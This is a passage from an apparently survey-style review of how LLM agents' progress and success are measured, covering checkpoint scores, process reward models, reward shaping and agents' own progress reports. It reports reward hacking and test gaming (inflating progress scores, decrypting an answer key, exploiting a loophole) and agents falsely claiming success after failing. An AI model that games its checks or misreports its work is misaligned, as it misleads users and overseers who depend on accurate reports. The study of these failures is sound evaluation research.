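An agent needn't control the whole run if its main contribution is a good start. Chen and colleagues let the agent begin the search and then handed it over to TuRBO. This combination scored 0.570, about the same as the agent alone (0.569) and higher than TuRBO alone (0.475), and it avoided most of the model calls that the agent would make on its own.

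How well agents compare with an optimiser depends heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues ran seven models on one task from each of the five areas and included a GP optimiser for reference. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.584, at a much lower price. The GP optimiser averaged 0.493, higher than GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It did badly on the molecule task, where every agent did well. On the other four tasks it averaged 0.530, and only GPT-6 Astra did better, with 0.579. This ranking is rough because there was only one task per area, but it shows that an agent isn't automatically the better choice for a numerical problem.

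### Full agents that improve programs

The best search structure still depends on the task when full agents write the candidates. Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, compared three systems that use Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a program, each with 1,500 tests. Their system, RoboPhD, holds small tournaments between programs. GEPA keeps every program that is best on at least one example. The third, a version of autoresearch, works in one long session and keeps a change only if it helps.

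RoboPhD did best on three of the four tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, its program solved 65.8%, while GEPA's solved 58.5% and autoresearch's 54.2%. But autoresearch did best on scheduling cloud computers, with a program of only 87 lines, after the researchers had closed a loophole that let it look up future availability. A simpler version of RoboPhD, which only compares the current best program with one challenger, did about as well as the full one. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of search structure from that of tools, since RoboPhD and autoresearch could run code while writing a new program and GEPA's model couldn't.

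Borthwick and colleagues cut the number of examples that GEPA and autoresearch used to validate each candidate from 200 to 100. The final programs did better on held-out tests in all eight comparisons, because the systems could try more candidates within their limited budget.

Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AgentGA*, looked at whether one long run or many short ones work better. They used 16 Kaggle competitions, a different set from MLE-bench, and measured the percentage of human teams that each system beat. AgentGA launches a series of fresh agents and gives most of them the files of a successful earlier agent. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash:

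| System | Human teams beaten, on average |
|---|---|
| AgentGA | 71.1% |
| Fresh agents that inherit nothing | 65.8% |
| One agent in a single long run | 61.2% |
| AutoGluon, a conventional automatic tool | 57.9% |
| AIDE | 57.6% |

Passing on files seems to help, but the 5.4-point gain over fresh starts could still be chance. The comparison with a single agent is uneven because most single agents stopped long before using up their allowed attempts. AgentGA had the same nominal allowance but ran 4.7 times as many experiments, at about 21 times the model cost. AIDE also had far less computation than AgentGA. AgentGA's lead over AutoGluon shrinks from 13.2 points to about 8.5 without one competition about bicycle rentals, where AutoGluon did very badly.

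During its search, AgentGA relied on a development score, calculated on random rows held out from the training data, and never used the Kaggle leaderboard. For a competition from July 2021, Tan and colleagues traced the search's winning program back through its ancestors. Over that lineage, the development score improved by 10%, but the share of human teams beaten fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. The test data came from a later period than the training data, so the held-out rows may have been a poor guide to test performance.

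## How can an observer measure progress before the task is finished?

An optimiser gets a score for every candidate it tests, but in most agent tasks the verifier gives only a pass or a fail at the end of the run, so a near miss gets the same zero as a hopeless attempt. On tasks so hard that nearly every run fails, this hides real differences between runs. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes two pairs of runs on a sales-analysis task. In each pair, only one agent had a package of written instructions for such work. All four runs failed, but on a detailed checklist the agent with instructions scored 0.48 higher than the other agent in one pair and 0.28 lower in the other.

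An evaluation at the end also comes too late for some purposes. A shop owner may have to decide halfway through whether an expensive run is worth continuing, and a tree search has to choose a branch long before any branch is finished. In training, a single final score gives useful and useless actions the same reward, which is known as the credit problem.

### Three meanings of progress

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. The task has four checkpoints: list the programs that use the old database, create the new tables, copy the records, and switch every program to the new database so that all the tests pass. The agent has passed the first three.

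The task is 75% done by the share of subgoals met, but it may be less than half done by the distance still to go. If switching the programs over takes 120 of the 200 actions in a full run, 60% of the work remains. If this agent manages the switch only one time in ten, its value, meaning its chance of eventual success, is 0.10.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes how to measure such chances. Researchers start the same agent from each checkpoint, with the earlier stages already complete, and record how often it passes the next one. If *q*ᵢ is the chance of passing stage *i* and every stage is necessary, the value after stage *j* is the product of the chances that remain:

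V = *q*ⱼ₊₁ · *q*ⱼ₊₂ · … · *q*ₖ

where *k* is the last stage. Say the four chances are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10. The value at the start is their product, about 0.08, and after three checkpoints it is 0.10. The share of subgoals has gone from 0 to 75%, while the chance of success has gone up by about two percentage points. (The product assumes that the agent's own half-finished work is as good a starting point as the prepared checkpoint, which may be too generous.)

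Progress in this sense is the change in the chance of success. It can be negative even when no checkpoint is lost, such as when the agent wastes half its remaining budget or deletes the only backup. A stronger agent that passes the last stage 90% of the time would have a value of 0.90 here.

Distance is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody knows how many actions remain. A common substitute is the similarity between the current state and the goal, but it can mislead. To free the bottom block of a nearly correct tower, an agent has to take the tower apart, so similarity falls as the solution gets closer. *AgentQuest* (2024), an early framework for measuring agents' progress, notes that on some benchmarks its progress score can fall during a run.

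### Checkpoint scores

Counting subgoals is the simplest method. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, did this for 1,013 problems of nine kinds, from household chores to web browsing. For a problem with K subgoals, their progress rate after step *t* is

*r*ₜ = max over *i* ≤ *t* of (1/K) · Σₖ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ)

where *f* is 1 if state *s*ᵢ matches subgoal *g*ₖ and 0 if it doesn't. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge brings the rate to 0.25. Because the formula keeps the highest score reached so far, the rate never falls, even if the agent later undoes its work.

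Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulated a small software company with 175 office and programming tasks. Each checkpoint has points, and the partial score is

S = 0.5 · (points earned / points available) + 0.5 · F

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With equal points for its four checkpoints, the database move would score 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Half of the credit is reserved for finishing, so a run that is nearly complete doesn't look nearly as good as a complete one.

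Partial scores can be far above completion rates, as these results show. The OSWorld figures come from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the harder successor to OSWorld:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
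| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly better partial score on OSWorld 2.0 than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. Newer models have since scored higher, but the comparison is still useful because a buyer who needs finished work would choose differently from one who is willing to finish a half-done job. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 43% on the tasks it failed, so many of its failed attempts included a good deal of useful work, or at least work that earned points.

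The two benchmarks' partial scores aren't comparable, because they use different formulas and depend on how finely each task is divided into checkpoints. Splitting "create the new tables" into five checkpoints would raise the database move's score from 75% to 88% without any change in the agent's work.

### Who writes the checkpoints?

People usually define the subgoals or checkpoints used to measure an agent's progress. Ma and colleagues labelled AgentBoard's subgoals by hand. For OSWorld 2.0, trained annotators wrote an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Two other people did each task from start to finish, and the team then ran several agents to find solutions the annotators hadn't expected. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) used published solutions to hacking puzzles to define its checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining initial access to the machine.

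Models can also write checklists, but may miss some conditions. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn task instructions into checklists without access to the benchmark's own list of conditions. Of 79 conditions, 49 had an exact counterpart in the checklists, 21 were merged, split or covered indirectly, and 9 were missing or only implied.

Scoring an agent against a list of checkpoints can penalize a good route that the list's author didn't think of. In the discount repair, an author who had watched one successful run might include "open the settings file". An agent that searches the whole project for "member" could see both labels in the search results and fix the bug more quickly without opening that file, but it would lose a point.

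One way to avoid this is to choose tasks with a single route. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals, and each of the hacking puzzles has only one solution path. Real tasks rarely have a single route. OSWorld 2.0 instead checks the final state against all the checkpoints, in no fixed order. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives credit for some earlier checkpoints when the final product is right, since an agent with a correct spreadsheet has evidently read its inputs. This helps only successful runs, so an agent that took an unforeseen route and failed just before the end can still get a very low score.

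### Estimating the chance of success

A count of completed checkpoints doesn't measure how hard the remaining ones are. A process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a trajectory, can be trained to estimate that difficulty. Such models were developed mainly for mathematics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper that released PRM800K, a large set of step-by-step labels, and showed that such labels can improve a model's reasoning.

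Paying people to label every step is expensive, so researchers often use reruns. In *Watch Every Step!* (2024), which applied this to agents, a model continues the task N times from a given step, and the average result becomes the step's score. With a pass-or-fail result, the estimate is simply

V̂ = successes / N

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which three of five continuations reach the correct answer. The estimated chance of success is 3/5 = 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22 and a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.88. Five continuations are therefore too few to show whether the agent is more likely to succeed or fail.

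A hundred reruns would cut the standard error to about 0.05, which is still too large to measure the progress made in most single steps. Progress is the difference between two estimates, and both contain errors. If a step raises the true chance of success from 0.55 to 0.60, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, which is larger than the gain. A hundred reruns for each step of a 50-step run would add up to 5,000. A process reward model trained on labels from many trajectories can average out some of the noise, which is one reason to use one instead of rerunning the agent each time.

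Rerunning an agent also has the same limitation as tree search, because the harness has to restore the environment first and can't undo every action.

An observer can also score either how good the agent's position is or how much the last step improved it. Suppose an agent with a 95% chance of success opens a file it has already read. A score based on the position's value rewards this pointless step because the chance of success is still high. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) therefore argues for rewarding the improvement, called the advantage, and for measuring it with a separate model, called the prover, rather than the model being trained. If the prover is too strong, it can succeed from almost anywhere, so its success rate gives trivial steps undeserved credit. *AgentPRM* (2025) combines the two kinds of score for agents. It calls the chance of success "promise" and the dependence of each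 step on the ones before it "progress".

Another method avoids reruns. *TRACE* (2026), which trains search agents, uses a separate, unchanging model to measure how much more probable the known correct answer becomes after each tool call. If a web page makes the right name much easier to predict, finding that page counts as progress. The method needs the answer in advance, so it is useful for training but not for watching an agent work on a new question. The paper's tests cover only short answers, and it is unclear whether the measure would be reliable for software repairs, which may involve several files and have many correct versions.

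### The progress advantage

A developer may not need a process reward model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning already provides a score for every step. The method compares an action's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model that training started from. If training made the action much more probable, the action presumably helped.

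The derivation begins with the usual training objective, which rewards success but penalises drifting away from the reference model. For each action, the model gets

*r*(*h*, *a*) − β · log(π(*a* | *h*) / π_ref(*a* | *h*))

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the size of the penalty. Let Q\*(*h*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* plus the best total the model can expect afterwards, with later penalties subtracted. At history *h*, the expected total for a policy π is then

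V(*h*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *h*) · [Q\*(*h*, *a*) − β · log(π(*a* | *h*) / π_ref(*a* | *h*))]

The best policy, π\*, maximises this sum while its probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives

Q\*(*h*, *a*) − β · log(π\*(*a* | *h*) / π_ref(*a* | *h*)) = β + λ

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. The right side is the same for every action, so the left side must be too. But the left side is also the expression in square brackets, and the average of a constant is the constant itself. It therefore equals V\*(*h*), the value under the best policy. Rearranging gives the result:

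β · log(π\*(*a* | *h*) / π_ref(*a* | *h*)) = Q\*(*h*, *a*) − V\*(*h*) = A\*(*h*, *a*)

Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. Earlier work had used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but only where the result of each action is certain. Here, Q\* already includes uncertainty about what a website or a customer will do next, so the formula also works for agents.

With β = 0.1, three possible actions in the discount repair might come out like this:

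| Action | Reference model | Trained model | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the settings file | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.11 |
| Print the member's rate | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Rewrite the correct formula | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

An observer who doesn't know β can still rank the actions, since β multiplies every score equally. Ordinary advantages average to zero when weighted by the trained model's probabilities, but these scores average +0.05 here because the penalty for the current action is subtracted in V\* and not in Q\*.

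The result is exact only if the trained model is the best possible policy for the objective, and nobody can confirm this for a real model. The observer also needs the actual reference model, which companies rarely release, so Oh and colleagues mostly used public base models instead. They extend the argument to training methods that clip each update instead of applying a penalty, but this part is weaker because they prove only that clipping keeps the model close to its starting point, while the formula requires the optimum. The score measures whatever training rewarded, so a bad habit looks like progress if training rewarded it.

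### How well does the progress advantage work?

The researchers first used it to choose the best of eight attempts at each task. The table gives average success rates over four benchmarks for tool use, online shopping and customer service:

| How to choose among eight attempts | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on average | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
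| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Choosing by progress advantage beat choosing at random on all four benchmarks, but about three quarters of the average gain came from two of them, WebShop and a set of airline customer-service tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, both models did better with a single attempt in which they always picked the most probable token than with the progress advantage. Gemma4-4B scored 48.5% with the single attempt and 43.3% with the progress advantage.

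A second test measured how well the score separated successful runs from failed ones, using the chance that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four models, the progress advantage reached 0.78 for the airline and 0.67 for a shop's customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the same trajectories, reached 0.64 for the airline and 0.82 for the shop.

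These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The formula scores single tokens, and Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining those scores into one number, then reported the best for each setting. With one fixed rule, the method still ranked first of eight at choosing attempts, but second at predicting success, behind Sonnet 4.6. The airline test has only 50 tasks, and the researchers don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

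A smaller experiment shows how much the reference model matters. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzle game Sokoban, so they knew the true reference model. The progress advantage picked a successful attempt for all 64 puzzles when they used that reference, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points when they used the public base model instead. Developers who keep their intermediate models could therefore get more from this method than outsiders.

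### Judging progress in hindsight

It is often easier to tell which steps helped once the outcome is known. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, built a training method called RePro on this. The agent estimates its progress at each step while it works. After the run, the same model rereads the whole trajectory, now with the result, and writes a new estimate *p*ₜ for each step. The reward for a step is

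β · (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)

where β is now just the weight of the reward. If the new estimates are 0, 20%, 60%, 40% and 90%, the steps between them earn 0.2, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, each multiplied by β. Another part of the reward encourages the live estimates to match the later ones, so the agent also practises judging its progress before it knows the outcome.

The idea came from a small trial on WebShop. When the agent had to estimate its progress before each action, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. Adding example trajectories with progress estimates written in hindsight raised the rates to 59.6% and 47.3%. But examples with random numbers and made-up reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so more than half of GPT-5.1's gain over its original rate came from something other than the estimates.

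Training gave clearer gains. The baseline in this table also states its progress at every step, but its rewards come only from the environment:

| Benchmark and model | Baseline | RePro |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 97.5% |
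| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 81.6% |

Part of the improvement comes from a warm-up stage, in which the agent learns from examples annotated by DeepSeek-V4. On WebShop, the best score with hindsight rewards was about 5 to 7 points higher than with the same warm-up and ordinary reinforcement learning. These rewards seem to have been unnecessary for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, since penalising badly formatted estimates was enough to reach 97.8%.

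RePro's estimates also separated successful from failed runs much better than the baseline's did. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average gap between successful and failed runs was 32 percentage points for RePro and 1 for the baseline. However, the RePro estimates in this comparison were the ones written after the result was known, while the baseline's were made during the run. Knowing the result probably helped, so the gap is weak evidence of how well an observer could follow a run still in progress.

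### When the score becomes the target

A progress score can work well for observing an agent but fail as a reward, because training favours whatever raises the score. Suppose an agent can do the database move in two ways. If it works cautiously, it always passes the first three of the four checkpoints and passes the last one 10% of the time. If it works boldly, it completes the whole task 60% of the time and otherwise passes no checkpoints.

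If each checkpoint gets equal credit, the cautious way scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775 on average, and the bold way scores 0.60. Training on this score would teach the agent the cautious way, which fails 90% of the time. With TheAgentCompany's formula, the cautious way scores only 0.9 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.44, so the bold way scores higher. A completion bonus helps in this case, but different probabilities could reverse the order again.

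Rewards for progress can also lead an agent to undo and repeat the same progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts the case of a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles. Similarly, a coding agent that earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass could earn 5 by breaking and repairing the same test fifty times.

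Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the discounted change in it. For a move from *s* to *s*′, the bonus is

F(*s*, *s*′) = γ · Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor that the task already uses for later rewards. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave

γᵀ · Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the potential is zero in every state where a run can end, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀). This total is the same for every run from the same start, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. For example, if the potential is 0.1 for each passing test and there is no discount, breaking a test subtracts 0.1 and repairing it adds 0.1, so the agent gains no bonus by repeating the two. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form changes the best policy in some environments.

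The condition about the end of the run is easy to overlook, but without it an agent can stop after three of four checkpoints, keep a potential of 0.75, and be rewarded for unfinished work. RePro's rewards are also differences between estimates, but they don't meet the theorem's conditions because the last estimate isn't subtracted at the end, each estimate depends on what happened later in the run, and the model being trained writes the estimates itself. Support for RePro therefore comes from its good experimental results, not from the theorem.

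Ma and colleagues also tried a cruder reward, which at every step equaled the agent's own live estimate of its progress. An agent could increase this reward just by claiming to be nearly done. On ALFWorld, the success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 78.5% to 65.6%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 91.4% to 96.6%.

### Evidence that agents can game progress scores

Yang and colleagues tested how easily an agent can raise a progress score without making more progress. The tasks consisted of creating, changing and deleting records in a small simulated environment. For each task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to write a trajectory that scored higher than an honest, half-finished one but had met exactly the same goal conditions by the end. A hidden program checked that the conditions matched. With three attempts per task, the model produced a matching trajectory for 15 of 18 tasks.

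A score that keeps the highest point reached, as AgentBoard's does, can be inflated by meeting extra conditions and then undoing them. Trajectories that did this scored an average of 0.25 higher than honest ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers undid part of an honest agent's work, the score didn't fall in any of 14 cases, which follows directly from its formula. A score based on the current state gave no credit for conditions that had been undone, also by design. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points to another safeguard, repeating the checks during a run, which shows whether progress continues, stalls or disappears.

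The model in this study was told to cheat, so the results don't show how often agents would cheat on their own. But agents have exploited weak checks without being told to. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answer key, and in the cloud-scheduling task an agent's program looked up future availability until the researchers closed the loophole.

Checks can also be too loose. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the stops, a driving route with the right stops passes. OSWorld 2.0 looked for such loopholes by reading trajectories and having coding agents attack the checks. It also looked for checks so strict that they reject correct work over harmless formatting.

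*VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models, which learn to score individual steps, can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming, whereas a trustworthy check of the final result is harder to game. Step scores are therefore safer to use alongside the final check than in place of it.

### Checking model judges against people

When no program can check the work, researchers often use a language model as a judge. It receives the goal, the trajectory or finished product, and scoring instructions. It may give one overall score or answer a list of yes-or-no questions. To check the judge's accuracy, researchers compare its results with those of people who independently score a sample of the same work.

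Simple agreement can look impressive by chance. If 90% of runs fail, a judge that fails everything agrees with a perfect human 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that fails everything gets a kappa of zero.

*AgencyBench* (2026) reports very high agreement (a kappa of 0.93) between Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, and four human experts on 50 tasks. But the judge was rating finished products, such as the look of a game or a web page. Trajectories can be much harder to rate, even for people. When Oota and colleagues compared agents' actions with their plans, human readers agreed only weakly with one another, so their ratings provide no firm standard for evaluating a judge.

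OSWorld 2.0 limits its judge to yes-or-no questions, which account for 11.5% of the total score. The team tested each question on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar, and kept it only if the judge was consistently right.

A sample for checking a judge should include not only ordinary runs but also runs in which the agent undid its own work and runs that end with a false claim of completion. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek judge and a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge were both off by only about 0.04 on honest runs. When work had been undone, however, the DeepSeek judge missed the loss in 4 of 14 cases and the Gemini judge missed it in 2. Attacks designed for each judge raised the DeepSeek judge's scores by an average of 0.07 and the Gemini judge's by 0.05.

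## Can agents tell how far they have got and when they are done?

An agent needs some idea of its progress to choose a sensible next action, and its own judgement often decides when the run ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model writes, such as a reply without a tool call, a call to a "finish" tool or an agreed phrase. Three use the framework's own record of the task or a limit on steps, and the documentation for the last one doesn't make clear what the decision depends on. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, records a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call, even though it has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

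An agent that stops too early leaves the job unfinished, and one that stops too late wastes its budget and may damage work that was already right. On tasks where agents usually succeed, most of their claims to have finished are true. But when an agent has failed, it often still reports success in its last message.

### Progress reports during a task

Much of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Barres and colleagues released in 2025. The agent works for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a language model plays the customer. In the shop tasks, a program checks for success by comparing the final database with the correct one. In the telecom tasks, it tests conditions such as the speed of the customer's connection. What the agent says doesn't affect the result. One telecom task required at least 200 megabits per second. In one run, the OpenAI model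 acting as the agent declared the task done when the measured speed was 27.5, and the harness stopped.

Wang and colleagues added one rule to the telecom tasks. Every message to the customer had to end with a tag:

| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task isn't finished |
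| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read the environment's state, without looking at the model's answer. The state doesn't show whether the agent has all the information it needs, so for messages before the first change, they accepted either of the first two tags.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.8 Max nearly always left the tag out. The other seven models that did all 114 tasks included it at least 93% of the time. This table gives the percentage of correct tags for five of those seven and for Claude Opus 5, which has results for 106 tasks:

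| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not reflect a formatting error. Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, so a harness that looked for the tag at the end of the message would never have found it.

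Most of the older models' mid-task errors were outdated tags rather than premature claims of success. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed, such as READY after it had changed a setting. The rest were COMPLETED. If a harness acts on the tags, an outdated tag would at worst keep a run going, but a false COMPLETED would end it.

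GPT-6 Astra's 48% looks worse than it is, because most of its errors came in two situations where it never used COMPLETED. Of the 135 replies it wrote after the task was complete, 18 came after it had handed the customer over to a human, which was the correct ending for those tasks. It may not have used COMPLETED there because the customer's problem still existed. Another 42 came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. On the remaining 75 replies it was right 65 times, or 87%. Waiting for the customer's confirmation is reasonable when the fault is on the customer's phone, although Wang and colleagues warn that their data don't show that caution was why it didn't use COMPLETED.

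Most of these models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they may do better in normal use. But reasoning isn't a complete solution, since Grok 4.6, which always reasons before it answers, was right only about half the time mid-task.

### Missing reports and wrong reports

StageIF is a controlled test with 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. The tasks are scripted because researchers can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation. The script stops at five points, and the model writes the next turn. At four of these points, the model should report the stage, and at the fifth it should call a tool without reporting.

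Suppose a user wants to move a meeting and notify the participants. The meeting has moved, but nobody has heard about it yet. The model should tell the user this and add the tag for an unfinished task. It can fail by leaving out the tag, getting the format wrong, naming the wrong stage, or sending the notifications without reporting first. These are the percentages of fully correct turns for three of the seven models in the main test:

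| Model | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

Every model except GPT-5.5 was significantly more reliable at the end of the task than earlier in it. Missing reports and premature tool calls caused most of the mid-task failures, and models reported the wrong stage in no more than about 14% of turns at any point. Many of the failures are harmless to the user. For example, a model that notifies the participants straight away may break the reporting rule, but it is still making progress on the task.

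A harness can repair a missing report much more easily than a wrong one. When three models had left out the tag, Wang and colleagues asked them separately what stage the task had reached, and 98% of the 2,654 answers were correct. When six models had wrongly reported an unfinished task as complete, they repeated the wrong answer to the same kind of question in all 820 cases. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the correct answer in the first was always NEEDS_INFO. Still, asking an agent to confirm its report seems to be a poor way to catch a false claim.

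Some false claims may come from the ambiguity of "done". In another test with nine models, the researchers removed the tool for the last step and said that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the user's task was just as unfinished as before. The models may have meant that nothing remained for them to do.

### How often is a claim of success false?

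A false success is a run in which the agent says it has completed the task, but the environment state shows that it did not meet the goal. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of a refund. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A program sorted the failed runs by the wording of the last message, and its labels matched a human reader's in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

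| Tasks | Successful runs | Failed runs | Share of failed runs that claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45% |
| Shop | 3,134 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 3% |

The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but it tended to use its reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

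In the shop, the agents falsely claimed success in 47% of the 895 failed runs, or about 421. If they also claimed success in all 3,134 successful runs, their claims were right about 88% of the time (3,134 / (3,134 + 421)). Another 24% of the failed runs ended ambiguously, and counting those as claims of success would lower the figure to 83%. Since 78% of all the shop runs succeeded, a claim of success should make the manager only modestly more confident that a run succeeded.

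In general, if *s* is the success rate and *f* is the share of failed runs that claim success, the chance that a claim is true is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) · *f*)

again assuming that every successful run claims success. On harder tasks with a success rate of 30% and the same *f* of 47%, this comes to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.47) ≈ 48%. The same habit of overclaiming therefore does much more damage on difficult work, where the user has the most reason to want a reliable report.

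Advani also analysed published runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. In 75.8% of the failed runs where the agent explicitly recorded whether it had succeeded, it recorded success. These models are now outdated, and the figure covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure. The other two recorded success whenever they finished.

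### Judges and confident language

A company could have a second model read each trajectory and flag suspicious claims. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in this role and scored them by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

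The best result from any judge with any prompt was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored when the agent's closing message was missing. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence. They consistently rated failed runs in which the agent claimed success as more likely to be complete than failed runs in which it admitted failure.

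This helps explain why the Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge used by Oh and colleagues did better, reaching 0.82 on customer service tasks for a shop. That judge had to separate successful runs from failed ones in general, which is easier if some of the failed agents say that they failed.

A simple text classifier did better at spotting false successes. It counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns which combinations go with false claims. It scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

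Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published rates imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in its test but only about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could catch only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so it is the better evidence for the classifier.

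Half of the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% level were real successes. When a version was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. For the simplest version, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area recovered most of the loss. Because the classifier learns from wording, an agent with a different style could evade it.

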